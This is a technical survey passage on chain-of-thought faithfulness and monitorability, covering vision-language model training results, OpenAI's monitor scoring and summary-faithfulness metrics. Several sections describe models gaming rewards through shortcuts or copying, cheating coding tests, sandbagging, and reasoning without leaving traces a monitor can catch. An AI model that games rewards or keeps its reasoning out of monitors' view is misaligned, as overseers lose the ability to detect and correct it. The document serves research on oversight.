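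The more general objection is that a score stops being good evidence once it becomes a reward. A hint test is informative because a model that mentions the hint presumably does so because of how it reached its answer. Training on the score can make the model mention hints regardless of how it reached its answer. In REMUL's comparison, for example, hint-only training raised the hint score but lowered both AOC scores. In work on vision-language models, training with a faithfulness reward led the model to rely on shortcuts.

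Researchers can still train for faithfulness, but they then have to measure the result another way. Zhou and colleagues used the same reward model for training and for evaluating how well the reasoning used retrieved documents. Their gain on that measure could therefore partly reflect the reward model's quirks, although their gain in accuracy couldn't.

Chen, Zhang and Cai were more careful, using a different language model for the final scoring and having two physicians check 300 claims by hand. The physicians judged 29.9% of the outcome-only model's claims in that sample to be unsupported, compared with 5.2% for the gated model. The sample was chosen to include many suspect claims, so the gap between the models is more informative than either figure.

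In MedAgent-R1, the model that provides the training reward and the final judge both check whether documents support the claims. A model could pass both checks while ignoring the documents when it chooses its answer, so even an independent judge can miss the same failure as the reward. The test with unrelated documents is better evidence of whether the model uses its documents, because training never rewarded it for giving worse answers when its documents were useless.

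## Accuracy, robustness and consistent reasoning in vision-language models

The faithfulness gate in MedAgent-R1 made a model less robust to useless documents, which a test of accuracy and faithfulness alone would not have shown. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy, robustness and reasoning-answer consistency in the same vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Apple published the study in February 2026 and revised it in May. Images are convenient for this purpose because the image determines the right answer, so any text that contradicts it is misleading.

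### False captions and false openings

The questions mostly test simple skills, such as counting objects or judging where they are. One asks whether the lamp in a picture is above the table, and the right answer is yes. Zhao and colleagues tried to mislead models in two ways:

- A false caption adds a line to the prompt: "This is an image where the lamp is not above the table."
- A false opening puts the same claim at the start of the model's own chain of thought, and the model continues from there.

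Each test also has a version that adds a correcting phrase, "But I could be wrong" after the caption or "But I think" after the opening. The false opening resembles the inserted-mistake test for text models, except that the mistake always comes first and the model can check it against the picture.

The main tests used five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly with reinforcement learning. False captions and openings lowered accuracy substantially, and the correcting phrases recovered some of the loss. Extra text alone didn't cause the drop, since the caption "This is an image" hardly changed accuracy, and true captions and openings raised it. But adding the correcting phrase to a true caption lowered accuracy again. The models seem to have followed whatever the text suggested instead of checking it against the picture. Forced guessing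 doesn't explain the errors either, since accuracy usually fell when the models could answer "I'm not sure".

Planted text might exaggerate the problem, but models also have trouble abandoning their own mistakes. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) collected errors that Qwen3-VL models had made unprompted, asked the models to try again, and reports that leaving the mistaken reasoning in view cut the correction rate by 18 to 26 percentage points.

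### How the judges scored consistency

A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the conclusion of each response's reasoning matched its final answer. Its instructions were to ignore whether the answer was correct and to allow changes of position during the reasoning. Two other judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B, scored the same responses, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of them, depending on the benchmark. Eight people labelled 600 responses, and their majority label matched Qwen3's in 91.8% of cases. In 41 of the 49 disagreements, Qwen3 labelled the response inconsistent and the human majority labelled it consistent, so the published inconsistency rates may be slightly too high.

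Zhao and colleagues call this consistency "faithfulness", but they say they don't measure whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. Like listener agreement in REMUL, consistency can't rule out a shortcut. A model that writes no reasoning also counts as consistent, because the judge is instructed to pass an empty chain of thought.

### Three outcomes after a false opening

A model that starts from a false opening can do one of three things, leaving aside responses that are both wrong and inconsistent.

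| What the model does | Final answer | Reasoning matches answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the opening | Wrong | Yes |
| Silently ignores it | Right | No |
| Corrects it in writing | Right | Yes |

Asked where some yellow apples were, SpaceR, one of the five models, started from a false opening that placed them at the top of the picture. Its reasoning concluded that they were at the top, but it gave the correct answer, "bottom right", without noting the contradiction. Another model, Vision-R1, started from the false claim that a boat was far from some potted plants. It wrote "Wait, no", went back and forth, and correctly concluded that they were next to each other.

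A response that corrects a false opening in writing is both robust and consistent, so robustness and consistency don't require different outputs, unlike source faithfulness and factuality in the bridge leaflet example. They conflict only when models rarely write corrections. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a share $r$ of the questions with false openings, and its written reasoning reaches the right conclusion on a share $k$. Then at least a share $r - k$ of its responses are inconsistent. If it answers 60% correctly but its reasoning reaches the right conclusion on only 20%, at least 40% are inconsistent. If accuracy rises without more written corrections, that minimum rises by the same amount.

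Even a written correction may not be based on the image. Vision-R1 justified its correction by quoting an image description that was not in its prompt. Other corrections relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that kites usually fly high.

### Robust models with inconsistent reasoning

The open models that best withstood misleading text were also the most inconsistent, even on ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' confidence. They used the probability a model gave the right option on the ordinary prompt to predict which questions it would still get right on an altered prompt. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

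| Model | Reasoning suppressed | False opening | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.722 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.818 | 0.637 | 0.653 |

On a measure that ignores which option is correct, SpaceR scores 0.732 and Vision-R1 scores 0.565. The paper's discussion overstates this gap because it compares Vision-R1's 0.565 with SpaceR's 0.958, which comes from a different measure.

SpaceR's answer without a false opening to its reasoning almost determines whether it answers correctly with one, as we would expect if it relied little on its written reasoning. Vision-R1 depended more on its written reasoning, and a false opening pushed its probability for the right option close to zero. Reasoning can also hurt accuracy when the question contains a false premise. On *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests this with questions about images, turning on explicit reasoning lowered average accuracy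 across five models from 60.9% to 40.2%.

Five models are too few to establish a general link between robustness and inconsistency, and SpaceR's robustness didn't extend to another task. When models had to draw a box around a described object, a false opening reduced the overlap between SpaceR's box and the correct one by 80%, compared with 11% for Vision-R1.

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro) lost less accuracy than the open ones and were much more consistent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the open models' weaknesses come from how developers train them, not from limits set by the task. I expect they are right, but the comparison isn't quite fair.

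Outsiders can't write into a closed model's reasoning, so the false opening was put in the prompt with a firm instruction to continue from it. These models also produce hidden reasoning first, so they may have chosen an answer before writing the reasoning that the judge read. That would make it easier to keep the visible reasoning and the answer consistent.

A model that detects a conflict between an image and its caption can still answer incorrectly. Given a picture of four bananas and a caption claiming there were none, Gemini-2.5-Pro counted four, then treated the question as a logic puzzle with the caption as its premise and answered zero. The response was consistent and acknowledged the conflict, but its answer was wrong.

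### What happened during training

To see where the inconsistency comes from, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves and tested it at intervals. As in REMUL, they compared several attempts at each question during training, here eight. An attempt earned 0.1 for using the required format and 1 if its answer was also correct.

The study compared three sets of training data. The first had 32,000 questions about spatial relations and 15,000 about counting. The second added 2,100 geometry problems. The third used the same questions as the second but added text to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, split equally among false captions, true captions, false openings and true openings. It included true captions and openings because a model trained only on false ones could learn to treat all added text as false.

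Accuracy rose during training, but consistency generally declined, even on ordinary prompts. The added text raised accuracy on prompts with false captions to nearly the level on ordinary prompts. It helped less with false openings and didn't stop the decline in consistency. This difference between captions and openings makes sense, because a model can ignore a caption and describe the picture from scratch, whereas a false opening is already part of its reasoning.

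The drift toward less consistent reasoning on ordinary prompts looks like a training trade-off. The judge scores consistency without considering whether answers are right, so higher accuracy does not by itself lower the score. But the training reward depends on the answer, regardless of what the reasoning concludes.

Results also varied a lot between random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run, sometimes more than they did when the data changed. Small differences between the three datasets could therefore be due to chance. The evidence for the downward drift is stronger, because it appeared with all three datasets and other groups have since found it too.

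### Why the combined reward collapsed

Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the reasoning agreed with it. This kept reasoning and answers aligned when the training questions had no added text. When they combined the new reward with the added captions and openings, training became unstable and often collapsed into copying.

In one example, the question is what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The answer is carrot sticks, but a false caption identifies them as celery sticks. Of two models trained with added text, the one trained with the ordinary reward described the scene and answered correctly, while the one trained with the combined reward repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks".

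They attribute this to true captions and openings, which offer an easy way to earn the full reward. To illustrate this for openings with invented numbers, suppose a model can answer 70% of questions from the picture alone, and half of the openings are true. The table gives its average reward, excluding the small format reward.

| What the model does | Correctness only | Correctness and consistency |
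|---|---|---|
| Always follows the opening | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answers from the picture but never corrects the opening | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Answers from the picture and corrects the opening when they disagree | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the ordinary reward, a model scores higher by silently ignoring the opening than by following it. The combined reward is zero for a right answer that contradicts a false opening, so the model scores higher by following it.

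Correcting a false opening in writing would bring an even higher reward, but training can reinforce only what a model already does some of the time. If none of the eight attempts at a question corrects its false opening, they all receive zero reward and the model learns nothing from them. Questions with true openings produce differences in reward between attempts, and those differences reinforce following the opening.

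This arithmetic fits openings better than captions, since a model can ignore a false caption and still be consistent. Copying captions may have helped on questions that the model couldn't answer from the picture, or the model may have learned to copy openings and then begun copying captions too. Zhao and colleagues present their own explanation only as a hypothesis. MedAgent-R1's gate, which worked, checked claims against retrieved documents, whereas this reward checked only that the response was self-consistent, which a model can achieve by copying.

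### Later evidence on accuracy and consistency

Later studies confirm that rewarding correct answers can make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, trained the same base model this way on spatial questions. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% and inconsistent responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found that such training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent hardly changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of correct answers that the reasoning didn't support therefore rose by nearly as much as accuracy did.

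The evidence from driving models is more mixed. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models trained to predict a car's path most accurately were among the most likely to give justifications that didn't fit their actions. Yet one of these models' training methods produced about 15% more consistent output than fine-tuning on examples.

The same studies also show that the trade-off can be avoided on ordinary inputs. Kancheti and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding consistency. The sum and the product in the table also include a reward for marking the right regions of the image.

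| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Sum of the rewards | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Product of the rewards | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency as a constraint | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Consistency and accurate description of the image as constraints | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The constraint requires at least 95% of correct responses to be consistent. Training gives consistency more weight when average consistency is below that level and less when it is above.

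How the rewards are scaled also matters, as Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, explain. This kind of training divides the differences between attempts by their spread. Late in training, all the attempts at a question may be right, so a summed reward differs only in consistency, and the division magnifies even small differences to full strength. Their method scales the two rewards separately and then weights them:

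$$A = \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{task}}-\mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_{\text{cons}}-\mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}.$$

Here $A$ determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt, $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards a correct answer in the right format, and $r_{\text{cons}}$ rewards consistency. The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ terms are the mean and spread of each reward across the attempts at one question. Setting $\beta$ below $\alpha$ keeps small differences in consistency from dominating $A$.

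This training improved both accuracy and consistency in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. It improved both on all five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but less reliably for the other models. On a set of visual puzzles, the share of answers that were both correct and consistent rose from 62.6% to 73.6%, while accuracy rose by only about one point, so the training mostly made the reasoning consistent with answers the model already got right.

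Jia and colleagues had a judge rank only the correct attempts at each question by the quality of their reasoning. Wrong answers got no credit, however well they agreed with their reasoning. Accuracy reached 55.9%, and 54.7% of answers were both correct and consistent.

### Training models to correct false openings

None of those three methods was designed to resist misleading text, and getting models to mention such text may not be enough to stop it from misleading them. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5-VL model on 50 pictures of polygons with misleading marks. When a misleading text hint was added, the share of cases in which the model erred without mentioning either the marks or the hint fell from 80% to 12%, but its overall error rate rose from 88% to 98%.

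Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, directly rewarded the model for correcting false details in its reasoning. They placed a false description of the image at the start of the reasoning and, in half of the attempts, added a phrase such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image." The model received extra reward for explicitly rejecting the false details, but only if its final answer was right.

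Accuracy after false descriptions rose from 19.5% to 50.7%, and accuracy on normal inputs rose from 43.5% to 68.7%. Some of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general, since the comparison is with the original model. Compared with a model trained only on correct answers, the average gain on four ordinary maths benchmarks was smaller, from 55.6% to 57.2%.

The added phrase probably helps because it ensures that some attempts at each question contain a correction that training can reinforce. Without the phrase or the extra credit, the maths average was 55.1%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Yin and colleagues explain that the model then tended to ignore the false description and use a shortcut to answer, which still earned the reward.

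The trained model answered 51% of the inputs with false descriptions correctly, but it reconsidered its view of the image in writing on only 43%. It therefore answered at least 8% correctly without written reconsideration. Some of those responses may have described the image afresh and stayed consistent, but the study didn't score consistency.

The training also used only false descriptions, so it avoided the reward for copying true ones that caused the earlier collapse. However, this could teach the model to distrust correct descriptions. On one maths benchmark, false corrections rose from 12 to 42 in 3,940 responses. They were still rare, but the study didn't test the model with true openings.

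## The cost of reasoning that others can read

Many developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, such as a coding model that plans to cheat on its tests. They need only enough information to tell whether the model cheated, not a full account of how it reached its output. Some evaluators therefore measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. The property can be harmful, such as deception, or harmless, such as whether the model used a hint. Making reasoning usable by a monitor lowers accuracy or requires more computing power.

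### Why a monitor may not need faithful reasoning

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a model that does long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4, because it has memorized that fact. Its chain of thought isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that has memorized the same fact can still follow it. Guan and colleagues conclude that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and add that it is hard or impossible to measure. The poor results of existing faithfulness scores in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests support them. Monitorability is easier to check, since researchers can build tests in which they know whether the monitored property is present.

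Monitoring a model's chain of thought can fail in two ways. The chain may lack the relevant information, which Guan and colleagues call a failure of faithfulness, or it may contain the information in a form the monitor can't understand, which is a failure of legibility. Emmons and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility from coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A chain with full coverage can still be unfaithful, since a model that took a shortcut could write out a complete derivation afterwards.

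The multiplication example favours the argument because everyone knows the missing step and nobody worries about it. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's name but writes only about income, the monitor can't infer the missing reason from general knowledge. The argument also gets weaker as models acquire knowledge that their monitors lack.

Another objection is that monitorability is measured only for properties that somebody chose to test. OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and OpenAI acknowledges that many properties remain untested. A faithful chain of thought would also help with problems that nobody anticipated.

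A monitor may also be right without relying on the reasoning, for example by guessing from the question. OpenAI checked for this by comparing monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. The monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting.

Other groups want to keep measuring both faithfulness and monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to publish how faithful and natural the reasoning is, as well as how effective monitoring is. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses everything it asks for. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise includes faithfulness among the things that monitorability tests should measure. Monitorability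 seems the better measure for a known list of misbehaviours, because researchers can compare the monitor's verdicts with the truth. It is a poor substitute for faithfulness when someone wants to know why a model did something.

### How OpenAI scores it

OpenAI uses three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's environment and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. The hint test works this way.
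- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a property that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

The score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

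The true positive rate (TPR) is the share the monitor flags among responses that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share it clears among responses that don't.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses involve cheating. A monitor flags 40 of those 50 and clears 855 of the other 950. Its score is the fraction of cheating responses it flags times the fraction of other responses it clears, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This monitor is right 89.5% of the time. A monitor that clears everything would be right 95% of the time, but its score would be 0 because it catches no cheating. A monitor that flags responses at random can score up to 0.25 by flagging half of them, so a score of 0.25 isn't evidence that the reasoning is informative.

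The g-mean² score does not depend on how common the property is. In this example, the monitor flags 135 responses, of which 30% involve cheating. If only 5 responses in 1,000 involved cheating, a monitor with the same two rates would raise about 100 false alarms and 4 correct ones, but its g-mean² would still be 0.72. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many false alarms a developer will have to investigate.

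Intervention tests need an adjustment, because some of the behaviour would have occurred anyway. If $p_1$ is how often it occurs with the intervention and $p_0$ how often without it, the effect is $TE = p_1 - p_0$, and the share of cases due to the intervention is

$$R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{TE}{p_1}.$$

If a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint's effect is 0.6, and the share of hinted answers due to the hint is 0.75 (0.6 / 0.8). The other quarter probably had nothing to do with the hint, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to find evidence of the hint in them. OpenAI's version of g-mean² for intervention tests accounts for this share.

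Models that ignore the intervention cause the same problem here as in hint tests. Guan and colleagues sample 30 responses to each question with the intervention and 30 without. They originally kept every question with a measured effect above zero. When the true effect is zero, about half of the measured effects will be above zero by chance, and the monitor is then penalized for not explaining changes that the intervention didn't cause.

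An apparent drop in monitorability late in a reinforcement learning run was a false alarm. It appeared in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the intervention pointed to. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the score was measuring noise.

The evaluation now splits each set of 30 responses into groups of 18 and 12. The first group is used to decide whether the effect is large enough to count (more than 1.96 standard errors), and the second to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect. If fewer than 10% of questions qualify, no score is reported. In the sandbagging test this happens from about step 600 onwards, which removes an apparent drop that would otherwise have looked like a training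 trade-off.

### The price of readable text

Researchers had measured a cost of legibility before OpenAI built these tests. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them. They then tried a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier:

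1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people became better at judging its solutions. But the prover remained less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. REMUL later also made reasoning easier to follow, but with lower accuracy than correctness-only training.

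In a prover-verifier game, a solution is legible if a weaker verifier can judge whether it is correct. The verifier has no access to how the prover found the answer, so the prover can take a shortcut and still receive the full reward, as with listener agreement in REMUL.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, dealt with a simpler kind of illegibility. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues report that their first model trained purely by reinforcement learning mixed languages in its reasoning, such as English and Chinese. For the next model they added a language-consistency reward to the reward for correct answers:

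$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}.$$

The language reward is the share of words in the target language, so a 200-word chain of reasoning with 180 English words earns 0.9 when the target is English. In tests on a smaller model, the language stayed consistent when this reward was used but became steadily more mixed without it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse. Guo and colleagues accepted this loss because people find the reasoning easier to read.

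This reward has even less to do with faithfulness than the verifier's judgement, because it only counts words. An invented justification in fluent English gets the full reward. A chain that switches between English and Chinese might describe the model's reasoning accurately, and a bilingual reader could follow it. Making the model write in one language could reduce faithfulness if the model then does some of its reasoning internally, though the comparison didn't test this.

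### The monitorability tax

Making a model's reasoning easier to read has drawbacks, and so does getting the model to write down the relevant information at all. A larger model does more computation for each word it produces, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model reasons. It then compared monitorability between models with the same average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition maths) and Codeforces (programming problems).

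Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

How much a developer gives up by making a model's reasoning readable depends on how they would otherwise use the computation. In an invented example, a large model has 100 billion parameters, a small one has 20 billion, and the computation for an answer is proportional to the number of parameters times the answer's length.

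| Option | Computation | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1,000 words of reasoning | 1 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small model, 10,000 words | 2 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Large model, 2,000 words | 2 | 73% | 0.55 |

At equal accuracy, the small model uses twice as much computation as the large one. But a developer willing to use that much computation could have let the large model reason for longer, so the tax can also be measured as a loss of 3 points of accuracy. OpenAI uses "tax" in both senses and describes the loss of capability as small, in return for much better monitorability. Its comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter a lot to a user whose model has to write ten times as much.

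The result is tentative. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one differed noticeably from the rest, which may be chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be larger or smaller on unfamiliar work.

Developers can reduce the overhead by asking for extra reasoning only in suspicious cases. OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Showing the monitor only the model's reply to the follow-up helped less.

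*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, uses "monitorability tax" differently, to mean the benefit that developers give up by not training directly on the content of a model's reasoning. Such training can improve a model at first, but too much of it makes the reasoning less informative.

### When models need to write less

One argument for reading a model's reasoning, made in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that long serial reasoning has to pass through the written text. A transformer, the usual design for language models, sends information through a fixed number of layers for each word. If a calculation needs more successive steps than those layers can handle, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and continue from there. The most serious misuse or misbehaviour would probably require sophisticated planning, which should therefore leave a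 written trace.

How much protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in OpenAI's models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* According to Inc. Russia, the models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. They found that the ability improves with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any further training) and with some architecture changes. They also studied how much models can control what they write in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

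Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or word fragments), its logarithm is

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts this at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token (its geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

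Better prediction plausibly helps a model answer without writing out its reasoning, because much of the text that models learn from gives results without the working. To predict the next word after "a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of", a model has to do the whole calculation before it writes anything, and pretraining rewards it for doing so.

Architecture can weaken the necessity argument more directly. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) discusses looped transformers, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. These pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more successive steps before writing a word. draganover also collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with ability without a chain of thought, and calls on all frontier labs to publish this relationship for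 their own models. Successive models differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the gain in ability is due to perplexity.

An invented example shows why this gain makes the reasoning weaker evidence. A monitor reads 1,000 responses, 100 of which rely on a shortcut that the developer wants to find. It flags 90% of the responses whose reasoning shows a shortcut and 5% of those whose reasoning doesn't. At first, the model has to write its steps down to use a shortcut. A later version can use one in 40 of those 100 responses without writing anything relevant.

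| | Every shortcut leaves a trace | 40 leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts flagged | 90 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Other responses cleared | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| g-mean² | 0.855 | 0.532 |
| Shortcuts among cleared responses | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 44 of 899 (4.9%) |

A response that the monitor clears is now about four times as likely to contain a shortcut, even though the model uses shortcuts no more often than before and need not have written anything false. The model no longer has to write down a shortcut to use it, so reasoning that shows no sign of one is weaker evidence that the response contains none.

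But how well a model performs without written reasoning shows only what it could leave out. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and it may still need to write on the longest tasks, the ones the necessity argument concerns. As with early-answering scores, a more capable model will also tend to look worse on this measure, even if the way it writes out its reasoning hasn't changed. Direct tests such as OpenAI's are better evidence of what a monitor will miss in practice.

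Training may recover some of what is lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a given question is

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

Here $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The reward is high when the output is hard to predict from the question but easy to predict from the reasoning. The reward requires no monitor and no labels for particular kinds of misbehaviour. This partly addresses the objection that monitorability covers only the properties someone chose.

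Bakker and Anwar tested this training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because of training to shorten it, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. The information that reasoning provides about the answer, $I(C;Y)$, cannot exceed the answer's entropy, $H(Y)$. If a model would answer "yes" half the time, reasoning that fully determines the answer provides 1 bit. If it would answer "yes" 99% of the time, even perfect reasoning can provide only 0.08 bits, so the reward provides little training signal when the question alone almost determines the output.

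## Summaries that score as faithful because they copy

A model can get a high faithfulness score with little skill by copying sentences from the document it is summarising. Most people who ask for a summary also want original wording, because they want something clearer than a few pasted sentences. Researchers call a summary extractive if it mostly copies and abstractive if it mostly rewords.

### How software scores a summary

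Suppose a news item reads, "The council will close the old stone bridge on Monday because engineers found cracks in two of its arches." A model summarises it as "Cracked arches force the council to shut a bridge." This summary is faithful. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) describes three kinds of software that could check it: entailment models, question answering and language-model judges.

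An entailment model estimates whether the summary follows from the document. The developers of FactCC, an early one, trained it on document sentences they had altered by simple rules. It labels each summary sentence only as supported or unsupported, so *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that it can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete invention. Later scorers such as SummaC and AlignScore give a number on a scale.

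Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, use question answering:

1. Software picks a phrase from the summary, such as "a bridge", and treats it as the expected answer.
2. A model writes a question to fit, such as "What do cracked arches force the council to shut?"
3. Another model looks for the answer in the document and finds "the old stone bridge".
4. The score is the overlap between the two answers, averaged over many questions.

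A common measure of overlap is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the found answer that is in the expected one and the share of the expected answer that is in the found one. Ignoring "a" and "the", these shares are 1/3 and 1, so F1 is 0.5. The reworded summary contains nothing false, but it gets half the score on this question that it would have got by copying the words "the old stone bridge", which would give an F1 of 1.

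A language-model judge reads a summary alongside its source document and decides whether the document supports it. According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), several studies found that these judges agree with people more than other scorers do, but recognise faithful statements much more reliably than unfaithful ones.

Copying is an easy way to score well with all of these methods. A copied sentence follows from the document, questions about it have the same answers in the document, and a judge can find the matching passage word for word. Rewording can lower the score either because the model changed the meaning, which is a real loss of faithfulness, or because the scorer failed to detect that the meaning was the same.

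### Coverage and density

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how much a summary copies. The usual measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, which introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries. Software goes through the summary from left to right and repeatedly takes the longest run of words that also appears in the article. If $F$ is the set of these copied fragments, $|f|$ is the number of words in a fragment and $|S|$ is the number of words in the summary, then

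$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that come from the article. Density is the average length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as 0, so it is high when a summary copies long passages. The table shows both for the bridge example.

| Summary | Lengths of copied fragments | Coverage | Density |
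|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the old stone bridge on Monday | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Cracked arches force the council to shut a bridge | 1, 2, 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cracked arches force the council to sell a bridge | 1, 2, 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The last summary is false but has the same coverage and density as the one above it, since neither formula measures meaning. A summary can be false even when every word is copied. Durmus and colleagues quote a system-generated summary that reads, "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." According to the article, she was born on that date. Coverage is 1.00 and density is 5.2, because the sentence joins a six-word fragment to a four-word one.

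### Early evidence of a trade-off

Durmus and colleagues had people rate sentences from five summarisation models of the time. The models were trained on either CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries stay fairly close to the article's wording, or XSum, whose one-sentence BBC summaries rarely do. The ratings exclude sentences copied whole from the article. The table shows PGC, which has a built-in copying mechanism, and the newer BERTSum, the only two models tested on both datasets.

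| Model | Training data | Three-word sequences not in the article | Rated faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGC | CNN/DailyMail | 13% | 70% |
| BERTSum | CNN/DailyMail | 39% | 95% |
| PGC | XSum | 97% | 40% |
| BERTSum | XSum | 98% | 61% |

Both models were much less faithful on XSum. People made these ratings, so faulty scoring software can't explain the drop. But XSum may have taught the models to add unsupported details as well as to reword. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, avoided the dataset because almost 77% of its human-written summaries contain hallucinations, a figure they take from Maynez and colleagues.

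The CNN/DailyMail rows also show that a model could copy less than another and still be more faithful. BERTSum used three times as many new word sequences as PGC and was 25 points more faithful.

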